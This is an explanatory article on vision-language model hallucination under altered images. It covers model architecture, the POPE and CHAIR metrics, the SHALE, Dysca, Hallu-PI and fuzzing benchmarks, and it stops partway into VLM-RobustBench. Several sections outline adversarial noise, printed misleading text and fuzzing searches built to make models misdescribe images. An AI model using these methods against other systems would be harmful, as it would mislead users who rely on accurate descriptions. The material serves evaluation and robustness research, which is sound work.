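# How image corruption, style transfer and adversarial noise affect hallucination in vision-language models

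## How a vision-language model reads an image and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text. Such models write captions, answer questions about photographs and read documents. They also describe things that are not in the picture, an error researchers call hallucination. Hallucination is a particular problem for people who cannot check the reply against the picture. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) pointed to visually impaired users of automatic captions, many of whom value a correct caption over a complete one.

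Most tests of hallucination use unaltered pictures. Some newer tests first blur the picture, redraw it as a watercolour, or add noise computed to mislead the model. The effect on the reply depends on how the model processes an image, and the size of the reported effect also depends on what the test counts as an error.

### From pixels to words

Take a picture of a brown toy bear on a couch in front of a television, 336 pixels on each side. In the computer it is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The vision encoder processes them first. In the models that matter here it is usually a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into square patches. Patches 14 pixels wide give 24 rows of 24, or 576 in all, and each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The encoder flattens patch $I_j$ into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix, a step that the textbook *From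 Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes as

$$\tilde{v}_j = W_{\text{patch}} \cdot \text{vec}(I_j) + b_{\text{patch}}$$

It then adds a vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers in which each patch's vector draws on all the others. By the end, the vector for a patch in the middle of the bear carries information about the couch and the rest of the bear as well as the patch's own brown fur.

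A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector of a fixed length. A connector therefore converts the encoder's features into "visual tokens" that the language model can use. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, the connector is a single matrix, $W$. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives the conversion as $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's features and $H_v$ for the visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network (an MLP), and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that this change improved results. According to *Script* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 passes all 576 visual tokens for a 336-pixel image to the language model.

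Other connectors compress the encoder's output. *BLIP-2* (2023) introduced the Q-Former, in which 32 learned queries collect information from the encoder's features. Only the queries' outputs, 32 vectors of 768 numbers, are passed on. The encoder CLIP ViT-L produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers for a 224-pixel image, so the Q-Former outputs less than a tenth as many numbers as it receives. Its designers intended this bottleneck to keep the information most relevant to text. The language model has no other access to the image, so it never receives what the Q-Former drops.

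The language model takes the visual tokens together with the question and computes a probability for every possible next token. It adds one token to the reply and repeats the computation:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If asked what is on the couch, the model might produce "a", then "teddy", then "bear". Each step depends on the image, the question and the words already written, and the formula does not guarantee that the image outweighs the other two. A word that usually follows in such a sentence can get the highest probability even with little support from the visual tokens. Researchers use the term "language prior" for the probabilities the language model assigns to words before it uses the image.

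The three-part design is still in use. Qwen (2025) kept it for the Qwen3-VL models, whose connector merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token. Qwen also added a route that feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The largest commercial systems have moved away from the three-part design. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 among models that learn from text and images in a single network from the start, with a smaller connector or none. Tests on altered images have mostly used open models with three separate parts, so their results apply most directly to that design.

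### Encoders that many models share

Developers usually take a finished encoder and build a model around it. Four families come up again and again in work on altered images.

OpenAI trained CLIP ViT-L on 400 million image-text pairs, pulling the features of each image and its caption together and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. *BRAVE* (2024) lists it at 0.3 billion parameters and EVA-CLIP ViT-G (ViT-g in some papers) at about one billion. EVA-CLIP was trained to predict CLIP's features for hidden parts of an image. SigLIP, from Google, follows CLIP but changes the training objective from a softmax, which compares each pair with the others in a batch, to a sigmoid, which scores each pair separately (*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, 2025). InternViT is the encoder of the InternVL models.

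LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 use CLIP ViT-L as their image encoder. BLIP-2 and its successor InstructBLIP use EVA-CLIP at 224 pixels (*Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning*, 2024), and so does the model in *BLIVA* (2023). LLaVA-OneVision uses a SigLIP encoder (*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, 2026). Among newer models, Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP-2, and *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP-style encoder and InternVL3.5 uses InternViT.

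Different models can even use image encoders with identical weights. *InstructBLIP* (2023) presents four versions that use different language models but the same image encoder, which stays frozen during training. A change to the picture that scrambles the encoder's features therefore scrambles them identically in all four, and any difference in the replies must arise after the encoder. Qwen3-VL's encoder started from SigLIP-2, but its developers trained it further, so the two are not identical.

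In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models from 70 encoders and three small language models and tested them on clean images across eleven benchmarks, including hallucination. Encoders that learned from captions, especially the SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP families, ranked highest on average, but the best encoder depended on the language model.

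### Invented, missed and misnamed objects

*SHALE* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes altered images, divides hallucinations into two groups. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the image, such as reporting a cat on a couch that holds only a toy bear. A factuality hallucination contradicts established knowledge, such as correctly naming a famous tower but giving the wrong year for its construction. Damage to an image could indirectly cause a factual error if the model mistakes one tower for another and then gives the correct date for the wrong tower. From here on, "hallucination" means the faithfulness kind unless stated otherwise.

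"Visual Instruction Tuning", which introduced LLaVA, describes showing the model a fridge that contained yogurt and strawberries. When asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt, the model wrongly answered yes. The paper suggests that it was treating the image as a "bag of patches", recognising the separate items but combining them incorrectly.

A model can get an object wrong in several ways, and a single accuracy score tends not to distinguish them. It may report a remote control that isn't there, miss a television that is, or misname an object, such as by calling a bear a dog. Yan and colleagues separate misnaming from the other errors by testing "entity type" and "existence" separately, but many tests don't make this distinction.

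The difference also bears on what causes the error. Rohrbach and colleagues discuss the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", written for a picture without a fork. A classifier working from the image alone predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. A language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" as the most likely next word. The fork therefore seems to come from the language prior rather than from misreading the image, and the captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make this kind of error. These models date from 2018 and were much smaller than today's.

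### POPE: yes-or-no questions

The most common hallucination test is POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced. It is a discriminative test, meaning one with fixed answers. The question is always whether a named object is in the image. The standard version takes 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators marked 80 types of object, and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. There are three ways to pick the absent ones:

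- **Random:** any objects that the photograph lacks.
- **Popular:** the objects most frequent in the whole collection that the photograph lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear together with those in the photograph, but are missing from it.

For the toy bear, random choice might give a giraffe, a pizza and an aeroplane. Popular choice might give a person, a car and a chair. Adversarial choice might give a remote control, a book and a chair.

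In POPE's adversarial split, "adversarial" refers only to how the questions are chosen. The split uses the same unaltered photographs as the other two, with no adversarial noise, so a low score on it is not evidence that a model is weak against attacks on the image. The choice of questions does make the split harder. In tests reported in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), InternVL2.5-26B wrongly confirmed 60 of 1,500 absent objects on the random split, 229 on the popular one and 361 on the adversarial one.

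Here is the scoring for one picture and two made-up models:

| Is there a … in the image? | Correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| teddy bear | yes | yes | yes |
| television | yes | yes | no |
| couch | yes | yes | no |
| remote control | no | yes | no |
| book | no | yes | no |
| chair | no | no | no |

Both models answer four of the six questions correctly, an accuracy of 67%, but model A invented two objects and missed none, while model B missed two and invented none. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, which is 3/5 for A and 1/1 for B. Recall is the share of present objects that the model confirmed, which is 3/3 for A and 1/3 for B. POPE's main score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.50, even though only A hallucinated objects.

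This happens with real models too. MultiModal-GPT, an early model that Li and colleagues tested, answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question and still scored an F1 of 66.67%. Neuhaus and Hein compared 17 more recent models. On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B ranked first, with an average of 217 invented objects and 98 missed per split, and PaliGemma-3B ranked last, with 46 invented and 340 missed. For measuring invention in particular, the number of false positives is more useful than the F1.

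A model's POPE accuracy may drop on altered images because it hallucinates more objects, misses more objects, or both. For example, if blur makes a model answer "no" to every question, its accuracy drops to 50% even though it invents no objects.

Some of the labels are also wrong or ambiguous. When Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel the 500 photographs, 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Many of the errors involved similar-looking objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and the ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear". With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth. Many models now also score above 90% on both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to tell them apart. *DASH* (2025) introduces a harder successor, DASH-B, built from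 pictures that had already led several models to say an absent object was present.

### CHAIR: objects in a caption

CHAIR, the older measure from Rohrbach and colleagues, is for generative tests, in which the model writes freely and someone (or some program) then checks the text. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

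A program searches each caption for the 80 MSCOCO object types, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It then compares the objects it finds with those that annotators outlined in the photograph or named in their own captions.

In one of the original examples, a model captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a *bench*", but the photograph shows no bench. One of the three objects mentioned (person, phone, bench) is hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 1/3 and CHAIR_s is 1/1. A second model left the bench out and scored zero on both. For the two captions together, CHAIR_i is 1/5 and CHAIR_s is 1/2. CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, gave the caption with the bench a higher score (0.87) than the one without it (0.54).

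CHAIR deliberately ignores missed objects because a caption is a summary and need not list everything. It counts a misnamed object as an invented one. If a caption calls a teddy bear a dog, CHAIR adds "dog" to the numerator but does not penalize the missing teddy bear. In POPE, the same mistake could produce two errors, one or none, depending on whether the test asks about dogs and teddy bears. CHAIR also cannot detect wrong colours or invented objects outside its 80 types, such as a lamp.

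CHAIR's main weakness is its sensitivity to caption length. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the captions were about 40% longer and CHAIR_s rose from 32.7% to 62.7% on the same images. If a change to the image makes a model write less, CHAIR can therefore improve even though the model has extracted less. Li and colleagues found POPE much steadier across four wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.78 points against 3.22 for CHAIR_i. This comparison somewhat overstates POPE's stability. It also used LLaVA, which answered "yes" at least 95% of the time under the standard wording, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer will have a steady score.

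### Three ways to alter the picture

Corruption degrades an image without targeting any model. Yan and colleagues use salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, as well as blur and JPEG compression. Blurring an image of a toy bear averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail such as the stitching on its nose, so neither people nor models can see it.

Adversarial noise also starts from the same pixels. The attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to the clean image $x$ and keeps every change within a perturbation budget ε:

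$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } k$$

With ε = 8/255, no colour value changes by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, so the bear looks much the same to a person. Rather than adding random noise, an optimisation procedure (PGD in *SHALE*) searches for changes that disrupt an encoder's features. Yan and colleagues ran this search on EVA-CLIP ViT-G, the encoder in the InstructBLIP models, and then gave the resulting images to about 20 models, many of which use other encoders.

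Style transfer keeps the content of an image, such as a bear on a couch in front of a television, but changes its appearance to that of a watercolour or a sketch. Almost every pixel may change, yet a person can still easily name the objects. The correct answers to some questions can change, however. In a pencil sketch, the answer to "Is there a teddy bear?" is still yes, but the answer to "What colour is the bear?" may no longer be "brown". A test that still lists "brown" as the correct answer would then count a faithful answer as a hallucination.

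## How hallucination tests with altered images are built and scored

To measure the effect of an alteration, a tester needs intact and altered versions of pictures whose contents are known. POPE uses photographs that people labelled, sometimes wrongly. These photographs have also been public long enough for many models to have trained on them. For SHALE, Yan and colleagues write a description first, generate an image from it, and then use the description as the answer key.

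### From a sentence template to a test item

SHALE's program starts from a template with slots for an object, an attribute, a relation and a second object. It fills the slots at random to produce sentences such as "A toy bear in brown in front of a television". Yan and colleagues wrote some of the word lists themselves and took others from collections such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The templates cover twelve things a model can get wrong about a picture: an object's type, existence, number, colour, shape, orientation, posture or expression, the wording of a text, and how two objects compare in size, are positioned or interact. For factuality, the program takes people, places and other entities from six fields, extracts claims about them from Wikipedia abstracts, and changes key details to make false versions.

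Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, then generates a picture of the scene. Yan and colleagues check each picture with VQAScore, the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture matches its description. Two models score each picture, and people review it if the average is below 0.85 or the variance between the scores is above 0.5. The second rule is redundant, because two probabilities that average at least 0.85 can't differ by more than 0.3. In a final check of 500 pictures, fewer than 5% had flaws, mostly small distortions that left the content intact.

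No one has to write the questions by hand, because the description already contains the answers. For the bear's colour, a yes-or-no question might be "Is the bear brown?" The multiple-choice version offers "brown" and three other colours from the same list, and the free-form version is the same question without the options. In the fourth format, the model describes the image. The yes-or-no and multiple-choice formats make up the discriminative test, and the other two make up the generative test. SHALE has more than 30,000 pairs of image and instruction in total.

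Yan and colleagues then alter the picture in four ways. They use the corruption, adversarial noise and style transfer described earlier, and they also put a distracting word or phrase inside the picture. For style transfer, the program adds a randomly chosen style to the description, and the generator produces the picture from the combined text. The paper doesn't state a perturbation budget for the adversarial noise.

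They also alter the question. One method replaces the wrong options with ones more similar to the correct answer, so that "raccoon" appears alongside "squirrel" instead of "goose". Another puts a false statement before the question, for example that there seems to be a squirrel in the forest. Combining the false statement with each of the four image changes brings the total to ten conditions, six of which involve altered text.

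The style condition has a weakness that the other three image changes do not share, because it generates a new picture from a new prompt. Blur, adversarial noise and inserted text are applied to a finished picture, so any difference in the reply comes from the alteration or from chance. The watercolour bear may sit at another angle or cover more of the television, and Yan and colleagues give no indication that the scene stays fixed. A drop in the style condition therefore mixes the effect of watercolour with the effect of a different drawing. A second, unstyled picture generated from the original prompt would separate the two, but they report no such control.

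### Dysca, the larger predecessor

SHALE builds on *Dysca* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same laboratory. *Dysca* combines a subject, an attribute, a background and one of 51 styles into a description, such as a purple refrigerator under a starry sky in fairy-tale style. Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, produced most of the images. The benchmark has 617,000 questions on 20 subjects, from animals and food to celebrities and film titles. The questions are split roughly equally among four scenarios: clean, corrupted, adversarial, and "print attacking", in which a wrong answer appears as text on the image.

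Dysca tests perception in general and does not label each wrong answer a hallucination. Its clean set mixes all 51 styles instead of treating style as a separate scenario. The variance of a model's scores across styles measures how much style matters.

Two of the cleaning steps affect the results. First, Zhang and colleagues removed "hard" corruptions because people could no longer judge the image's style and content. This makes sense for a test with one correct answer, but it limits the corruption scenario to damage that leaves the answer easy to see. Second, they ran the six best models and deleted questions that the models got wrong or found no correct option for. The best models still make mistakes on the released questions, so presumably a question was deleted only if all six failed. Zhang and colleagues observed that nearly all the deleted items were faulty. Still, a question that all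 six models miss might also reveal a shared weakness, and a hallucination test should keep such questions. Together with the other filters, this step removed nearly 40% of the items.

The remaining data are fairly clean. In the preprint *Dysca* (2024), a hand check of about 7,700 images found 167 faulty ones (2.2%). Leaving them out changed no model's score by more than 0.61 points.

Tests on generated images are useful only if their results carry over to real images. Zhang and colleagues compared Dysca's ranking of models with the rankings of the same models on three other benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.70 with MMBench, 0.90 with OCRBench and 0.46 with SeedBench-2, which contains only realistic images. When they used just Dysca's realistic styles, the correlation with SeedBench-2 rose to 0.64. So how models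 rank on paintings and sketches is only a rough guide to how they rank on photographs.

### Accuracy and judged answers

A program scores the discriminative questions by extracting the chosen option and calculating the share of correct answers. The question format can greatly affect the score. On Dysca's food pictures, Emu2-Chat picked the right dish from several options 97.8% of the time, so it could evidently recognise the food, but it answered only 49.2% of the true-or-false questions correctly, which is about chance level. SHALE's discriminative score is the mean of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice accuracies, so it would understate how well a model with this problem recognises images.

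SHALE uses a large language model to judge free-form answers. The judge receives the picture's content, the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and decides whether the reply is free of hallucination. The share of replies that pass is the non-hallucination rate. Unlike CHAIR, this method can catch a wrong colour or an invented relation between two objects. Dysca compares each caption with the original prompt using a text-similarity model, whose score may barely change if a single word is wrong in an otherwise accurate caption.

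Yan and colleagues neither name their judge nor report how often it agreed with people. A newer benchmark, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of the likely error by comparing four automatic hallucination scores with human verdicts. The best score, in which a GPT model grades the severity of the whole reply, matched the human verdicts 80% of the time. A yes-or-no score for each reply matched 74% of the time, and two scores that check a reply claim by claim matched 64% and 62% of the time. The yes-or-no score was also too strict. Its published recall, F1 and accuracy imply that it flagged about half of all replies, while people flagged roughly three in ten.

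Random errors by a judge make the effect of an alteration look smaller than it is. If the judge is wrong about a share $e$ of replies, in both directions and regardless of the picture, then

$$\text{measured change} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true change}$$

With an error rate of 20%, a real drop of 10 points is measured as 6 points. Errors that depend on the picture are harder to correct for. For instance, a judge that is stricter with vague captions would exaggerate the effect of blur.

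### The no-image baseline

Models can sometimes answer correctly without the image, so testers measure how often this happens by asking the questions alone. The Dysca preprint reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.1% without images on ScienceQA, an older benchmark where random guessing would score 24.2%. On Dysca, the same model scored 38.7% without images, barely above the 37.5% expected from chance.

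A high no-image score may mean that the language model knows the answers, or that the combined model saw the test items during its training on images and text. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) separates these causes by giving the questions, without images, to both the vision-language model and the language model it was built from. If the vision-language model does better, some of the test has probably leaked into its training data. Without images, Sphinx-X-8x7B and Monkey-Chat beat their own language models by about 14 points on average.

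Yan and colleagues adopted two measures. "Multimodal gain" is how much a model's score improves when it sees the image, and "multimodal leakage" is how much better the model scores without the image than the language model it is built on. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, leakage was zero on both SHALE and POPE, and gain was 41 points on SHALE and 28 on POPE. Part of that difference in gain comes from the question format. POPE has only yes-or-no questions, so random guessing scores 50%, which leaves less room for a gain than the 38.1% chance score on SHALE.

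Without images, 21 models scored an average of 0.400 on SHALE. This score is low partly because the scenes are assembled at random, and a language prior does little to help a model predict details such as a purple refrigerator. Yan and colleagues report this baseline only for the discriminative questions, not for free answers or captions.

### The resistance rate

Accuracy before and after an alteration shows only the net change. A model may lose some correct answers and gain others, and the two can cancel out. SHALE therefore adds the resistance rate, the share of originally sound answers that stay sound:

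$$RR = \frac{\sum_k c_k \, a_k}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Each item $k$ is a pair of image and instruction. $c_k$ equals 1 if the model answers the clean version without hallucination and 0 otherwise, and $a_k$ is defined the same way for the altered version. The denominator counts the items whose clean version the model answers without hallucination, and the numerator counts the items for which it answers both versions without hallucination.

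Here is a made-up model that answers ten questions about clean, blurred and redrawn pictures:

| Pictures | Questions 1–6 | Questions 7–8 | Questions 9–10 | Accuracy | Resistance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | right | right | wrong | 80% | – |
| Blurred | right | right | wrong | 80% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Redrawn | right | wrong | right | 80% | 6/8 = 75% |

Judged by accuracy alone, redrawing the pictures did nothing. The resistance rate shows that the model lost a quarter of its correct answers.

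Some of that loss can be due to chance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 85% on clean pictures. If a harmless change makes it guess again, its accuracy stays at 85%, but it repeats only a quarter of its correct guesses, so its resistance rate is 0.8125/0.85, or about 96%. With yes-or-no questions and the same clean accuracy, the rate would be 91%. A resistance rate slightly below 100% therefore doesn't prove that the alteration had any effect.

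In the generative test, this kind of turnover seems to be large. The average resistance rate is 0.711, so about 29% of the sound answers became hallucinated after an image change. Yet the average score over the four changes is only 12% below the clean score. Both figures can hold only if roughly four in ten of the originally hallucinated answers became sound after an image change. Noise and blur are unlikely to have corrected that many mistakes. Inconsistent judging, chance variation in the replies and the new scenes in the style condition are more likely explanations.

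A different problem with the published resistance rate for discriminative questions is that it includes the altered questions in its average. The paper calls it only an "average", but the accuracy scores show what it includes. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right on 0.788 of the clean items and 0.778 of the styled ones. It must have been right on both versions of at least 0.788 + 0.778 − 1 = 0.566 of the items, so its resistance rate for style is at least 0.566/0.788, or 0.72. The same calculation gives minimums of 0.73 for corruption, 0.70 for adversarial noise and 0.47 for inserted text, and the four minimums average 0.66. The published figure of 0.591 is too low to come from image changes alone.

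The separate scores for each condition are a better guide to the effect of an altered image than the published resistance rate, which also reflects how models respond to false statements. InternLM-XComposer2 lost less than two points of accuracy to style transfer, corruption or adversarial noise, but a false statement before the question cut its accuracy from 0.922 to 0.349. Its resistance rate of 0.586 is the fourth lowest of the 21 models. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B has the second-highest resistance rate, 0.857, largely because false statements hardly affected it, even though its clean accuracy was only 0.698.

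### Average results on SHALE and Dysca

These are SHALE's averages over 19 open models and two closed ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max:

| | Clean | Style | Corruption | Adversarial noise | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative: accuracy | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.816 | 0.600 |
| Change from clean | – | −0.009 | −0.004 | −0.033 | −0.249 |
| Generative: non-hallucination rate | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.578 | 0.530 |
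| Change from clean | – | −0.028 | −0.020 | −0.118 | −0.166 |

Average discriminative accuracy rises from 0.400 in the no-image baseline to 0.849 with the clean image. Corruption removes about 1% of that 0.449 gain, style transfer 2%, adversarial noise 7% and inserted text 55%. When Yan and colleagues combined inserted text with a false statement before the question, average accuracy fell to 0.369. This is below the no-image baseline because the models were following false information, which is a different failure from getting too little information from the image.

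Style changes, corruption and adversarial noise all lowered scores more in the generative test than in the discriminative one. The gap was widest for adversarial noise, which lowered generative scores by nearly 12 points and discriminative scores by 3. Inserted text hurt discriminative scores more, perhaps because a written word can match one of the answer options. The small effect of corruption applies only to the degradations tested. Yan and colleagues report one score for all of them combined, which does not show how quickly answers worsen as blur or noise gets stronger. Hallu-PI, an earlier benchmark with human annotations, covers perturbed images in more detail.

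Dysca reports similar results. Corruption changed the scores of its 26 models by between −1.3 and +1.6 points, and 11 of them did slightly better on corrupted images. Wrong answers printed on the images lowered scores by about 10 points on average. In one example, the word "False" written on a picture made GPT-4o answer incorrectly when asked whether a person was playing the piano. Adversarial noise lowered scores by 1 to 41 points, depending mainly on the vision encoder.

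Dysca's finding that mPLUG-Owl-2 is the model most robust to printed text looks doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report a loss of 1.24 points, but their table lists the same score and loss for the model under corruption, which suggests a copying error. In SHALE, inserted text cut the model's accuracy from 0.814 to 0.497.

### Fuzzing: searching for harder alterations

SHALE and Dysca test every model on a fixed list of image alterations. Software testers often use a more aggressive method called fuzzing, in which a program keeps changing the input until the software fails. Zhou and colleagues adapted fuzzing to test for hallucination. They start with 2,170 image-question pairs, many from existing benchmarks, and apply "mutations" graded from easy to extreme.

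An easy image mutation extends the background and adds stickers, logos or text. At the next grade, the model receives several copies of the picture, some rotated, cropped or blurred, and has to rely on one of them. The medium grade lowers the quality of all the copies, and the hard grade redraws them in other styles. In the extreme case, the input combines several different pictures, only one of which is relevant. Text mutations get harder in a similar way, from irrelevant sentences to false claims attributed to an expert.

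Each mutation also has five strength levels. A search program combines mutations and levels into recipes, tries them on small batches of questions, and returns more often to the recipes that cause the most hallucination. It does this separately for each type of question.

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models than those in SHALE, and error rates rose with each step from the original items to the full adaptive search. GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 27.7% of replies to the original items, 34.3% after mutation without an adaptive search, 36.4% with a simple search and 38.7% with the full one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate rose from 29.8% to 42.7%. GPT-5.2's errors about objects rose from 22.6% to 58.8%, while its errors in following or refusing instructions fell from 45.6% to 24.9%. Some mutations add reminders to answer only from visible content, which may have reduced the instruction errors.

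These figures do not measure the effect of altering the image alone, because the search also changes the text, making the average prompt about 17 times longer. The search also selects for failure, so its results are closer to a worst case than to the error rate a user would see. The results table contains at least one mistake, because the row for Gemini 3 Flash under non-adaptive mutation is identical to the row for Qwen3-VL-8B under the full search.

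## What noise, blur, weather and resampling do to answers

SHALE's combined corruption score is less than half a point of accuracy below its clean score. In tests that report each type of corruption separately, the loss ranges from zero to more than 30 points.

### Kinds of damage and how testers set their strength

Most testers take their corruptions from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for image classifiers. Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, describe 19 of them in four families:

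| Family | Examples | What a higher level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle | Larger random shifts in pixel values, or more pixels affected |
| Blur | Defocus, motion, zoom, glass | Wider smearing, or pixels moved further |
| Weather | Fog, frost, snow, spatter, brightness | A denser overlay, or a more overexposed picture |
| Digital | JPEG, pixelation, contrast, saturation, elastic distortion | Heavier compression, larger blocks, stronger colour changes |

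Shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. Glass blur swaps pixels with their neighbours, so the picture looks as if it were taken through frosted glass. Elastic distortion warps the picture by stretching it unevenly.

Each corruption has five levels. Level 1 is supposed to disturb the image only slightly, and level 5 is hard even for people. The levels have no common unit, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur may remove different amounts of information. Even within one corruption, a higher level isn't always more of the same change. For saturation, levels 1 and 2 wash the colours out, while levels 3 to 5 exaggerate them.

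### Invented objects in damaged photographs

Few corruption tests measure hallucination directly. An early one is *Hallu-PI* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which tested 12 models from 2023 and early 2024. Annotators collected good-quality photographs covering 11 types of object, and a program added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage. Three other conditions were four pictures joined into a grid, a cropped picture, and a misleading prompt. The set has 1,260 altered images.

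The annotators recorded the objects in each picture, their number and colour, and how they were related. The discriminative test pairs a question whose answer is "yes" with one whose answer is "no", and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always answers "yes" would score zero. For the generative test, a program extracts the objects named in the reply and calculates the share missing from the annotators' list, which is a version of CHAIR_i.

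Ding and colleagues published results for nine models under the four ordinary corruptions. The averages below are calculated from those results, and all figures are percentages:

| | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired accuracy, nine models | 31.9 | 29.7 | 30.3 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Paired accuracy, GPT-4V | 47.3 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 47.8 | 34.0 |
| Paired accuracy, CogVLM | 49.0 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
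| CHAIR, nine models | 67.3 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
| CHAIR, GPT-4V | 66.1 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 60.9 | 65.4 |
| CHAIR, CogVLM | 62.0 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 69.8 |

On average, image corruption made both paired accuracy and CHAIR scores slightly worse, and digital corruption did the most harm. The two scores did not always change together in individual models. Under digital corruption, GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, lost 13 points of paired accuracy, but its CHAIR score barely changed. CogVLM, an open model, lost less than a point of paired accuracy while its CHAIR score rose by almost eight.

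GPT-4V may simply have missed more objects in the corrupted images, which lowers paired accuracy but not CHAIR. The paired score can't confirm this because it penalizes a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" equally. The paper also reports two values for GPT-4V's paired accuracy under weather corruption, 47.8 in one table and 40.1 in another, so small differences are weak evidence.

The CHAIR scores look too high even on clean pictures, where they imply that GPT-4V invented two thirds of the objects it named. A likelier explanation is that the annotators' lists of objects are incomplete. If the model names an object that annotators listed anywhere in the benchmark, the scoring program counts it as hallucinated unless it is on the list for that picture. A real tree in the background would count as a hallucination if the annotator had left it out. With so many false alarms, a moderate rise in true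 hallucinations would be hard to see.

Ding and colleagues found much larger effects when they joined four pictures into a grid. LLaVA-1.5's paired accuracy fell from 43.0 to 8.0, and the share of GPT-4V's replies with a hallucinated object rose from 63.3% to 98.3%. But each question concerns a single panel, such as the top left. A model that correctly describes a dog in a neighbouring panel gets the same penalty as one that makes up a dog, so the score also measures whether the model can find the right panel.

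Cropping raised GPT-4V's share of hallucinated replies from 33.3% to 73.3%. Most of the cropped pictures showed English letters, and Ding and colleagues suggest that models assume the whole alphabet is present even when part of it has been cut off. The scores differ by multiples of about 3.3 points, which implies that the test used only about 30 pictures.

Lost detail doesn't seem to explain all the errors on blurred pictures. When Ding and colleagues added a reminder to concentrate on the image, GPT-4V's paired accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 41.8 to 49.3, above its score on clean pictures without the reminder. The blurred pictures evidently still contained enough information to answer many of the questions the model had got wrong. The reminder might have helped just as much on clean pictures, but the paper gives no score for that.

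### Accuracy under 133 settings

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) covers a much wider range of damage, with 49 types of alteration. Forty-two come at three strengths, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The latest version covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The detailed figures below come from the first version, which tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Its averages leave out two "thinking" models that reason at length before they answer.

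VLM-RobustBench measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not hallucination. A wrong answer might name something that isn't in the picture, but it could also come from a miscount or a failed calculation, and the score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

The questions come from two existing benchmarks. MMBench, with 869 questions in the sample, mostly tests perception. MMMU-Pro, with 532, asks about university subjects and demands more reasoning. To compare them, Saxena and colleagues first measure how much the picture helps, which they call visual gain:

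$$VG = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}$$

This is the same quantity as SHALE's multimodal gain. They then express the damage as a share of it, the relative corruption error:

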